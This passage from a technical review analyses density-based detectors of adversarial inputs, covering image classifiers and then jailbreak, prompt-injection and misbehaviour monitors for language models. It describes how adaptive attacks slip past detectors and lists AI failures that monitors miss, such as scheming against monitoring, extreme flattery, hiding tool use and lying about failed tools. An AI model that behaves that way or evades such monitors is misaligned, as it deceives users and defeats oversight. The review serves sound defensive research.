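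The evidence for the guarantee is experimental. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the first class's detector was 0.92 whether PGD took 20 steps or 500. An attacker needed an average $L_2$ change of 1.5 to defeat the whole system, compared with 1.1 for the best earlier detector. On MNIST, the figures were 5.65 and 3.68. These results are good, but they show only that running the same kind of attack for longer does not help. Tramèr calculated that the results implied 90% accuracy at an $L_2$ distance of 1.7, when the best classifiers reached 66% at half that distance.

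Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to withstand their attacks, because it was simple and its designers had tested it carefully. They then found that the informed attack used in those tests wasted part of its allowed change, because it raised the score of whichever wrong class was easiest, even if the classifier had chosen another class. When they attacked one target class at a time instead, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% for the version that checks an ordinary classifier, and from 55% to 37% for the version that replaces it, at a false positive rate of 5% and a limit of 8/255. Adversarial training achieves more than 37% without any detector.

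Unlike most of the others, this defence did not fail completely. Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered its accuracy by only one more percentage point, so the new figures are probably close to correct. But they are still estimates, and Tramèr and colleagues note that the defence "is not certified".

Some detectors are certified, meaning their guarantees are mathematically proven. Tramèr cites one by Sheikholeslami and colleagues that provably handles 37% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a distance of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The best certified classifier he found reached 39% and 33% at half those distances, almost exactly as the reduction predicts. A certificate fully answers the objection for the images and distances it covers, but it gives no guarantee for the other 60% or more of the images.

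### Combining several scores

Another reply is to make the attacker satisfy several different tests at once. A detector from 2025 fits a Gaussian mixture with eight components to three scores instead of fitting it to the features themselves:

- The first measures how densely clean data surround the image's values on a few hidden units. The designers choose the units that react most strongly to FGSM.
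- The second compares the classifier's answers before and after simplifying the image, by blurring it and reducing the number of brightness levels.
- The third measures the image's variance along directions in which clean images hardly vary.

The mixture flags inputs that are more unusual than 90% of clean ones. Its designers tested it with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that includes the detector's likelihood and allows an $L_2$ change of up to 5. They tested I-defender in the same way. The table gives detection accuracy on clean and attacked images together, including those from STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

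| Images and network | Three-score mixture | I-defender |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.989 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 0.896 | 0.492 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.745 | 0.469 |
| STL-10, ResNet-50 | 0.544 | 0.475 |

If half the inputs are attacks, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and so does flagging everything. A detector that accepts 90% of clean inputs and misses every attack scores 0.45. I-defender's 0.469 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 therefore means that it caught about 4% of the attacks, while the three-score mixture caught about 59%. On STL-10 the new detector caught only about 19%. (A second set of results gives it 0.619 there, apparently for the same test.)

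The older density detectors failed as badly as I-defender. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.474, and kernel density combined with a measure of the network's uncertainty scored 0.489. These failures are more convincing than the new detector's successes, because a detector that withstands one attack may still fail against another.

There are two reasons to doubt the higher scores. First, the evaluation counted an attack as caught, even when the detector missed it, if the classifier still gave the right answer. A high score can therefore reflect a robust classifier or a weak attack, which may explain why even I-defender reached 0.953 on MNIST. Second, some detectors did better against informed attackers than against uninformed ones. The three-score mixture's accuracy on the VGG-13 network was 0.803 when the attacker did not know about it and 0.896 when the attacker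 knew everything. An informed attacker can ignore the extra knowledge and use the uninformed attack, so stronger attacks than the informed one tested must exist.

The combination also did not clearly account for the result. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the third score alone reached 0.792, higher than the mixture's 0.745. That score closely resembles the detector based on principal components, which Carlini and Wagner found useless on CIFAR-10 and defeated on MNIST, so its success here needs independent confirmation.

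Combining tests helps only if no adversarial input can pass all of them. One detector combined two tests, and its designers expected every adversarial image to fail at least one. The first test flagged images whose classification changed under random noise, which catches inputs very close to a boundary. The second flagged images that took too many steps to push across a boundary, which catches inputs with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues started from high-confidence adversarial images, moved them gradually back towards the originals, and often found a point in between that passed both tests.

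## Whether the fitted density is accurate enough

A density detector can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Fitting a mixture to hundreds of features takes more data than most classes have, and even a perfect fit can give an unfamiliar input a higher density than any clean input. Harmless changes such as image compression can lower an input's density more than an attack does.

### Counting the parameters

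Suppose a network has 512 features in its penultimate layer, and a defender fits a mixture of five Gaussians to each of ten classes. Each component's covariance matrix has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 free entries. The fifty components together have 6,566,400 covariance entries, 25,600 mean entries and 40 free mixture weights, or about 6.6 million parameters. Fitting one Gaussian per class would reduce the total to about 1.3 million, and sharing one covariance matrix across the classes would reduce it further to about 136,000.

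CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a five-component mixture has an average of 1,000 images per component. Each image supplies 512 measurements, which gives about four measurements for each parameter the defender has to estimate. The Bayesian information criterion would usually rule out such a model, because with 5,000 images each extra component has to raise the log-likelihood by about 112 per image to offset the penalty for its parameters.

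### Covariances from too few images

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so it is very sensitive to errors in the smallest variances. A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ images has rank at most $n-1$. With 300 images and 512 features, at least 213 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero. The matrix then has no inverse, so the distance is undefined. Ahuja and colleagues warn that mixtures make this problem worse, because every component of every class needs its own matrix.

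With more images than features, the matrix is invertible but may still be inaccurate. It can be ill-conditioned, meaning its largest variance is many times its smallest, so small errors in the data cause large errors in the inverse. The table shows what to expect for 512 Gaussian features whose true variance is 1 in every direction. The range of variances comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices.

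| Images in the fit | Smallest and largest estimated variance | Average squared distance, images in the fit | Average squared distance, new clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one component) | 0.08 and 2.94 | 512 | 1,055 |
| 5,000 (one class) | 0.46 and 1.74 | 512 | 571 |
| 50,000 (tied covariance) | 0.81 and 1.21 | 512 | 518 |

With 1,000 images in the fit, new clean images have about twice the squared distance of the fitted images, although both come from the same distribution. A threshold that passes 95% of the fitted images would flag nearly every new one. Zheng and Hong set their thresholds on training images, which is safe only if each component has many more images than features. Setting the threshold on separate clean images prevents the false alarms but doesn't correct the covariance estimate.

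A few odd training images can also distort the estimate, which is the problem that motivates *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025). If 99 feature values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, adding a single value of 30 raises the mean to 0.3 and the variance to 9.9. A feature value of 6 then moves from six standard deviations above the mean to only 1.8.

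### Remedies for a poor covariance

Tying the covariance uses images from all classes to estimate one matrix, so ten classes supply ten times as many images as a single class would. But the shared matrix may fit none of the classes well, because the covariances of real classes differ.

Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance $S$ with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

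Here $\mathrm{tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance over the $d$ features. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the extreme variances of 0.08 and 2.94 in the first row of the table become 0.17 and 2.75. A variance of zero would become 0.1, so a singular matrix would become invertible. A widely used estimator by Ledoit and Wolf calculates $\alpha$ from the data. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies this estimator to a covariance shared by all object classes. The gain from shrinkage is clearest when data are scarce. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which aims to detect requests that a dialogue system was not built to handle, found that shrinkage did especially well with five or ten examples per class.

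The other approach is to reduce the number of features. Ahuja and colleagues averaged neighbouring values in groups of four and then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which removed up to 90% of the dimensions. Reducing 512 features to 51 would cut the numbers needed for the fifty components from 6.6 million to about 69,000. An extra component would then have to raise the log-likelihood by only 1.2 per image. Even after this reduction, their mixtures detected attacks no better overall than single Gaussians did.

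### What PCA may discard

PCA drops the directions in which clean features vary least, but an attack may be easiest to detect in those directions. If clean features have a standard deviation of 0.05 in some direction, a shift of 0.3 is six standard deviations and adds 36 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. This contribution is lost if PCA drops that direction. Shrinkage can also hide the shift. If the average variance is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, shrinkage raises the variance in that direction to about 0.10, and the shift adds 0.9 instead of 36.

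Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested a network with 512 final features. A classifier that used only the nine directions of highest variance was 94.1% accurate, while one limited to the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. But out-of-distribution and adversarial features varied more than clean ones even in the low-variance directions, so a defender who keeps only the directions the classifier needs may discard evidence of an attack.

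### High density is not the same as typical

Even if the fitted density is exactly right, a feature with a high density score may not resemble clean data. In a 512-dimensional Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a sample from the mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32, so nearly all samples lie at a Mahalanobis distance between 20 and 25. The density is highest at the mean, where the log density is 256 above that of a typical sample, but samples practically never fall near it.

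This happens because density is probability per unit of volume, and there is very little volume near the mean. A ball around the mean with half the typical radius has $2^{-512}$, or about $e^{-355}$, of the volume of a ball with the typical radius. The density inside the smaller ball is at most $e^{256}$ times that of a typical feature, which is not nearly enough to make up for the smaller volume. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the gap in log density grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

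A detector that flags only low densities gives its best score to a feature at the mean, and it gives better scores to data that vary less than clean data. Suppose features from an unfamiliar source have the same mean as the clean ones but half the standard deviation in every direction. Their squared distances average 128, compared with 512 for clean features, so nearly all of them have a higher density than any clean feature.

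Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues observed such a reversal in models of whole images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a network that computes an exact density for each image, and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar data. The table gives the average score in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

| Training data | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
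|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

Glow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave images of house numbers a higher log density than CIFAR-10 test photographs, on average by about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same reversal. But Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher density. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

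Müller and Hein found a similar failure in a classifier's features, which are often easier to model than the pixels these models describe. They took the features that SwinV2-B, an ImageNet network, produced for OOD images and changed only their length. The Mahalanobis detector caught all of them at twice their original length, but accepted all of them at half their original length and even at zero. Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce short features, which probably explains why the detector had missed some of these apparently easy cases.

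Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Their test works on batches of $M$ inputs:

1. Average the negative log density over the training data and call the result $\hat{H}$.
2. Draw many batches from separate clean data, and record how far each batch's average is from $\hat{H}$.
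3. Choose a threshold $\epsilon$ that, for example, 99% of these clean batches stay within.
4. Flag a new batch if

$$\left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H} \right| > \epsilon$$

For a single feature from the 512-dimensional Gaussian, the left-hand side is half the difference between its squared distance and 512, so the test would flag the mean. The test becomes more sensitive with larger batches, but an attack detector usually has to judge one input at a time. The test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

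A feature can also be abnormal even if its density is typical of clean data. It could be 22.6 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and exactly at the mean in the other 511. Its squared distance would be about 512, the average for clean data, so even the two-sided test would accept it.

### Subtracting a background distance

Directions that contain no evidence can obscure the evidence in others. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with two simulated classes whose inputs had 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Only the first feature distinguished the classes, with a mean of −1 in one and 1 in the other. For out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, its mean was −3 or 3.

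An OOD input is thus eight standard deviations from the nearest class in the first feature, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the other 1,023 features add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 45, so the distances of clean and OOD inputs overlap, and the AUROC was only 83%.

The proposed correction is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the squared distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$ to a single background Gaussian, fitted to all the clean data without class labels:

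$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(h) = \mathrm{MD}_c(h) - \mathrm{MD}_0(h)$$

Here $\mathrm{MD}_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$, and the detector uses the smallest relative distance over all classes. In the 1,023 uninformative features, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel. The first feature still gives an OOD input an average relative distance of about 56, compared with about zero for a clean one, and the AUROC rises to 100%.

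Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100. The 120 directions of highest variance helped separate CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, and the rest mostly added noise. This is the opposite of what Kamoi and Kobayashi found for OOD and adversarial inputs, so the best directions to keep depend on what the detector is meant to catch.

The next table gives AUROC in percent. Fine-tuning means further training of a general-purpose network on the clean data's own classes.

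| Clean and OOD data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Known and unknown bacteria (DNA) | Convolutional network | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, no fine-tuning | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

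The correction helped in every test without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the ordinary distance was often as good or slightly better, perhaps because the extra training removes uninformative features. But more training does not always help the ordinary distance. On the DNA data, its AUROC fell from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% at the end, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%.

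Ren and colleagues also replaced the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a more flexible density model. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the flow raised the ordinary score from 74.9% to 76.1% but lowered the relative score from 81.0% to 78.3%. Subtracting the background therefore helped more than making the density more flexible.

*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the method's statistical assumptions often do not carry over to other datasets, and that it works less well in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate. The simulation doesn't address this objection, because its features were independent and each class had 10,000 training examples.

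None of these tests included attacks, and subtracting the background could make attacks harder to detect. If an attack pushes a feature far along a direction that all classes share, both distances grow by about the same amount, so the relative distance hardly changes. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that adversarial features were unusual in low-variance directions, and all classes may share some of those directions.

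### Removing the length of the features

Müller and Hein's correction, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the tied covariance, and does the same to each new feature vector. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). This scaling made the covariances of different classes more alike. The deviation score fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for the DeiT3 transformer. It stayed at 0.05 for the transformer that already fitted the assumptions well.

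The correction was tested on 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of OOD images. The table gives the percentage of OOD images each detector accepted when its threshold was set to pass 95% of clean images, so lower is better. The last column shows the transformer whose features were already close to Gaussian.

| Detector | Average of 44 networks | SwinV2-B | Well-fitting transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
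| Softmax confidence | 52.7 | 43.4 | 46.5 |
| Gaussian mixture, normalised features | 56.3 | 57.7 | 38.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 41.6 | 25.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 36.9 | 30.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9 | 30.6 | 31.5 |

Mahalanobis++ beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks. It also fixed many of the failures on plain and noisy images. With SwinV2-B, the ordinary detector accepted at least 10% of the images in ten of seventeen such tests, and Mahalanobis++ did so in none. The fix was less reliable for some other networks. One DeiT3 model failed fourteen tests with the ordinary distance and fifteen with Mahalanobis++.

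The Gaussian mixture did worse on average than softmax confidence. Müller and Hein write that attempts to adapt mixtures to already trained networks at ImageNet scale have not succeeded so far. The number of parameters may be part of the reason. With 1,024 features, separate full covariances for 1,000 classes have about 525 million free entries, and ImageNet has little more than a million training images. Kim and Yoon still assume one Gaussian per class, with a covariance shared by all classes, in their 2026 detector.

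Even with the correction, about a third of the OOD images went undetected, and these tests did not include attacks. There is less evidence on attacks against larger images, but on STL-10 the three-score mixture caught only about 19% of informed attacks.

### Telling attacks from JPEG compression

People often compress, resize and crop images, so a useful detector has to tolerate such changes. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* tested whether the Mahalanobis distance does. The researchers generated 1,002 fake faces and used PGD to alter them so that twelve deepfake detectors would classify them as real, changing no pixel value by more than 2/255. They also took 3,350 real faces from videos and saved copies as JPEG files.

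They expected the attacked images to have low-density features and the JPEG copies to stay close to ordinary images. To check, they took penultimate-layer features from each of two deepfake detectors, fitted one Gaussian to the features of real faces and another to those of fake faces, and used the distance to the nearer mean as the score. The table gives AUROC with attacked images as the positive class.

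| Attacked images compared with | ForAda | SigLIP+DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| All other images | 0.427 | 0.515 |
| JPEG copies, quality 80 | 0.072 | 0.182 |
| JPEG copies, quality 60 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

The result was nearly the reverse of what they had expected. In 82% to 99% of pairs, the harmless JPEG copy looked more suspicious than the attacked image. Flagging small distances instead of large ones would not solve the problem, because overall the attacked images were no further from the means than other images. The attacked images started as generated faces and the JPEG copies as video frames, so part of the difference may come from the pictures themselves.

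Adding earlier layers seemed to solve the problem in the small pilot. Two of the five layers still scored worse than chance against JPEG copies (0.463 and 0.193), but a regression on all five separated every attacked image. That detector then caught no attacks on the full data, where the researchers had refitted the Gaussians to all the images and the distances were several times as large.

The paper attributes the larger distances to a broader covariance, but a broader covariance should make distances smaller. A change in shrinkage is a more likely explanation. The researchers used the Ledoit-Wolf estimator, which shrinks heavily when there are few images, keeping the smallest variances from getting too small. With many more images, it shrinks less, so those variances fall and the distances grow.

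Compression also hurt methods that don't use Gaussians. Another detector in the same study measured how eight deepfake detectors responded when an image was cropped. It falsely flagged 87.2% of images with estimated JPEG quality below 50, compared with 6.7% at 90 or above. The study's most successful method compared a detector's output before and after smoothing the image. Its AUROC on attacked face swaps was 0.89, but fell to 0.68 after JPEG compression at quality 80 and to 0.47 at quality 70.

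Results for other harmless changes are mixed. Miller and colleagues found that noise present only at test time caused false alarms in their experiments with kernel density. Kaul and colleagues report that their detector, which does not rely on a fitted Gaussian, kept an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUROC of 0.99 on images with Gaussian noise. They take this as evidence that the detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks, though noise is only one of many kinds of corruption in the benchmark they used.

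### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, and one input in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are clean. The detector catches 95 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

AUROC does not show what share of a detector's alarms are real, because it does not depend on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and has a 5% false positive rate. If one input in ten were an attack, 68% of its alarms would be real. If one in a thousand were an attack, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real, assuming the detector still caught 95% of attacks.

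A false-positive rate of 0.1% depends on the far tail of the clean scores, where the fit is hardest to check. In a class with 5,000 images, only about five lie beyond the threshold for that rate. A defender could instead calculate the threshold from the Gaussian, which for 512 features gives a squared distance of about 617. But if the real squared distances had a standard deviation of 64 instead of 32, about 5% of clean inputs would exceed that threshold, fifty times as many as intended.

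The deepfake study shows how class proportions can mislead. To tell fake faces from real ones, the researchers added a rule tuned on 5,000 fake and 2,000 real images. The rule caught 825 more fakes and wrongly flagged 392 more real images, which looked like a clear gain because the set had more fakes than real images. It flagged an extra 16.5% of the fakes and an extra 19.6% of the real images. In the competition, which gave much more weight to real images, their system classified only 43% to 57% of those correctly. With one fake per thousand images, the rule would add about 1,200 false alarms for every extra fake it caught.

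## Whether the method carries over to language models

An attack on a language model is usually a prompt. A jailbreak gets the model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an image. The attacker can write the prompt from scratch, so there is no small limit $\epsilon$ on the change and often no clean original.

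The features also differ, because a language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector called a hidden state for each token at every layer. A defender therefore has to choose which layers and tokens to use. In Llama-3-8B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

Language models also have no small, fixed set of classes, because they output free text. Many detectors therefore fit one Gaussian to harmless prompts and another to harmful prompts. The boundary between the two Gaussians is then the detection boundary. Some detectors instead fit a single Gaussian to harmless text and flag anything far from it.

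### Subtracting two distances

Let $d_B$ and $d_M$ be the Mahalanobis distances from a hidden state $h$ to the harmless (benign) and harmful (malicious) means. With tied covariance and equal priors, the log-odds derived earlier become

$$g(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_B(h)^2 - d_M(h)^2\right)$$

Separate covariances or unequal priors only add a constant, which the threshold can absorb.

Like any log-odds, this score doesn't measure how unusual a hidden state is. Suppose the harmless mean is (0, 0), the harmful mean is (4, 0), and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. A hidden state at (4, 0) scores 8, and so does one at (4, 50), which resembles neither group. One at (0, 50) also resembles neither group, but it scores −8 and is classified as clearly harmless.

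### Following the text as the model writes it

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this score to the model's answer as well as the prompt. They found that the hidden states of jailbreak prompts often overlap with those of harmless prompts, because the attacker has disguised the request. As the model writes its answer, its hidden states drift towards the harmful region. The drift took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B and began almost at once in Vicuna-7B.

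Their detector, TrajGuard, works as follows:

1. Run 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through the model. At each chosen layer, reduce the hidden states to 64 dimensions with PCA and fit one Gaussian to each group, with shrinkage.
2. At every new token, compute $d_B - d_M$ at eight layers.
3. Smooth the result over the last eight tokens, average it over the layers, and blend it into a running score that keeps 80% of its previous value.
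4. If the running score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, pause and ask a judge whether the text so far is harmful. The judge is normally the same language model with a special prompt. If it answers "safe", reset the score and continue.

The reduction to 64 dimensions cuts each covariance matrix from about 8.4 million free entries to 2,080, which 8,000 instructions can support.

The paper squares the distances in its analysis but takes square roots in its implementation notes, which changes the score. With square roots, the difference in the example above is 4 at (4, 0) but only 0.16 at (4, 50), so a harmful answer that is also unusual could stay below the threshold.

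To choose the layers, Liu and colleagues define a harmful region that contains 90% of the harmful examples. They then push the hidden states of known jailbreaks in random directions, record how far each must move to leave the region, and keep the eight layers with the smallest median distance. This criterion is odd because a jailbreak that already lies outside the region has a distance of zero, so a layer where most jailbreaks look harmless would rank first. The paper doesn't compare this choice of layers with any other.

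The tests used twelve kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful answer. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are separate language models trained to recognise unsafe text, and here they checked only the prompts.

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
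| Mistral-7B | 75 | 26 | 9 | 10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 24 | 8 | 5 |

The paper reports that TrajGuard stopped 95% of attacks on average, leaving a 5% success rate, but this counts attacks that would have failed anyway. Of the attacks that worked on the unprotected models, it stopped about 92%. It was weakest against requests written in a cipher, where it cut the attack success rate from 29% to 14%. On a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the average attack success rate was also 5%.

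It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the Gaussians. The Gaussians alone raised false alarms on 18.4% of harmless prompts. The judge alone, checking every 40 tokens, raised them on 1.0%, the same rate as the full system. The paper gives no attack success rates for either version. It does show that the Gaussians save time, since the full system added 190 milliseconds per answer and the judge alone added 750.

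The judge caused some of the remaining failures. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on similar attacks, the success rate of cipher attacks on Mistral-7B fell from 19% to 10%. The Gaussians must already have flagged the additional attacks that the new judge stopped, because the judge receives only flagged text.

The 18.4% is far above the false-alarm rate of at most 0.5% that Liu and colleagues aimed for when they set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of harmless scores. The detector checks a new score at every token. If scores at different tokens were independent, 47% of harmless answers of 128 tokens would cross such a threshold at least once. Requiring three crossings in a row reduces false alarms, but less than it would with independent scores, because smoothing makes neighbouring scores similar.

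More than half of the harmless test prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe questions on sensitive subjects. Vicuna-7B had a false alarm rate of 37% on these with no defence, presumably because it refused to answer. TrajGuard added 1.5 percentage points on XSTest and none on ordinary instructions. Liu and colleagues did not test attackers with full knowledge of the detector, and they acknowledge that such attackers might evade it.

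### Contrastive scores and nearest neighbours

Representational contrastive scoring (RCS), which Hua and colleagues proposed in 2025 for vision-language models, also subtracts one distance from another. It first trains a small network at each layer to separate harmless from harmful hidden states. One version then uses Mahalanobis distances, and its score would be the log-odds above if the distances were squared and the covariance tied. Another version, K-nearest contrastive detection (KCD), takes the distance to the 40th-nearest harmless example minus the distance to the 40th-nearest harmful one. This compares how densely the two groups surround a prompt without assuming that either is Gaussian.

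In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) compared KCD with their detector of the same name, but did not test the Mahalanobis version. SALLIE uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token. At each layer it computes the share of harmful examples among the 3 to 11 nearest neighbours, then averages those shares over a range of layers. It needs no extra network or generated text.

The comparison also included EEG-Defender, which scores a hidden state by the difference between its cosine distances to the average harmless state and the average harmful state. This resembles a two-Gaussian detector that assumes equal spread in every direction. The table gives results on held-out jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless inputs, some of them images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs accepted, so guessing gives 0.5.

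| Detector and model | Balanced accuracy | Text jailbreaks missed | Harmless text flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG-Defender, Vicuna-7B | 0.45 | 82% | 77% | 53% |
| KCD, Gemma-3 | 0.80 | 31% | 4% | 34% |
| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | 0.85 | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| KCD, Phi-3.5 | 0.87 | 17% | 32% | 9% |
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 0.88 | 39% | 0.5% | 11% |
| KCD, SmolVLM2 | 0.54 | 96% | 7% | 1% |
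| SALLIE, SmolVLM2 | 0.68 | 30% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini as a judge | 0.94 | 7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The detector closest to a plain pair of Gaussians did worse than guessing, but it ran on a different model and did not use the images. SALLIE and KCD performed almost equally on Phi-3.5, although KCD caught more attacks and SALLIE raised fewer false alarms on text. A commercial language model that classified the input directly beat them all. SALLIE's designers ran the rival methods, so an independent comparison might favour SALLIE less.

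KCD's learned networks were also unstable. On Gemma-3 text, three training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32.

The thresholds did not carry over well to new harmless text. Azov and colleagues set every threshold in the table, except the GPT judge's, to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. On the test set, the detectors flagged between 0.2% and 77% of harmless text. Almost all the harmless validation text consisted of exam questions, whereas the test set had hotel reviews, general instructions and questions about short passages. A defender who calibrates on one kind of harmless text therefore can't expect the same false alarm rate on another.

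The results on unfamiliar attacks were also surprising. On Gemma-3, SALLIE missed 1% of the prompt injections from one image benchmark but all 140 from another, whose layout did not appear in the training data. On Phi-3.5, it missed none from either benchmark.

### One Gaussian for ordinary conversations

A detector fitted only to harmless text needs no examples of attacks, so it might catch kinds of harm that nobody anticipated. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using a benchmark called MOOD. They trained a guard model, which labels conversations safe or unsafe, on a narrow set of conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of failure left out of its training. Most of these failures involve a model misbehaving without any attacker.

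The density score used one Gaussian fitted to the activations of the guard model's last hidden layer on safe conversations. The Mahalanobis distance was added to the guard model's own score, with the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The table gives the percentage of failures caught with Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

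| Failure | Guard model | Guard model and Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 |
| Scheming against monitoring | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The Gaussian helped with every kind of failure, most of all with jailbreaks. The paper's headline average, which includes familiar unsafe conversations, rises from 38.8% to 44.8%. Over the seven new kinds alone, it rises from 31.3% to 38.1%. With the Qwen2.5 models, the best combination of a guard model and a density or similar score matched or beat a guard model twenty times larger. But the combined detector still missed more than 90% of the tool-related failures and nearly all the insecure code.

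The distance also rose for inputs that were unfamiliar but harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but combining it with the Gaussian flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian cut this to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged at 44.8%. This probably works because the few Swahili examples greatly raise the estimated variance in the directions in which they differ from the rest of the data. A few unusual examples can have the same effect on image detectors.

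A developer can repair false alarms this way only after finding them, and the repair may make the detector miss harmful conversations. Attackers sometimes write harmful requests in less common languages, but the Swahili test contained only harmless conversations, so it doesn't show whether the refitted detector would still flag harmful ones.

### Which layers, and how good a density

As with image classifiers, the best layer varies. SALLIE's calibration chose the first half of Gemma-3's layers for text and the second half for images, but on SmolVLM2 it chose late layers for both. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the signs of a backdoor were strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. Its detector therefore monitors every layer. It takes the change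 $\delta_\ell$ in the last token's hidden state from layer $\ell$ to the next, and computes

$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert$$

where the division is coordinate by coordinate, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the means and standard deviations on clean data. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations, so it needs only 4,096 variances per layer in Llama-3-8B. According to the paper, the most revealing changes are in coordinates that hardly vary on clean inputs. That agrees with what Kamoi and Kobayashi found in image networks, and it suggests that TrajGuard's reduction to 64 high-variance directions may discard useful evidence.

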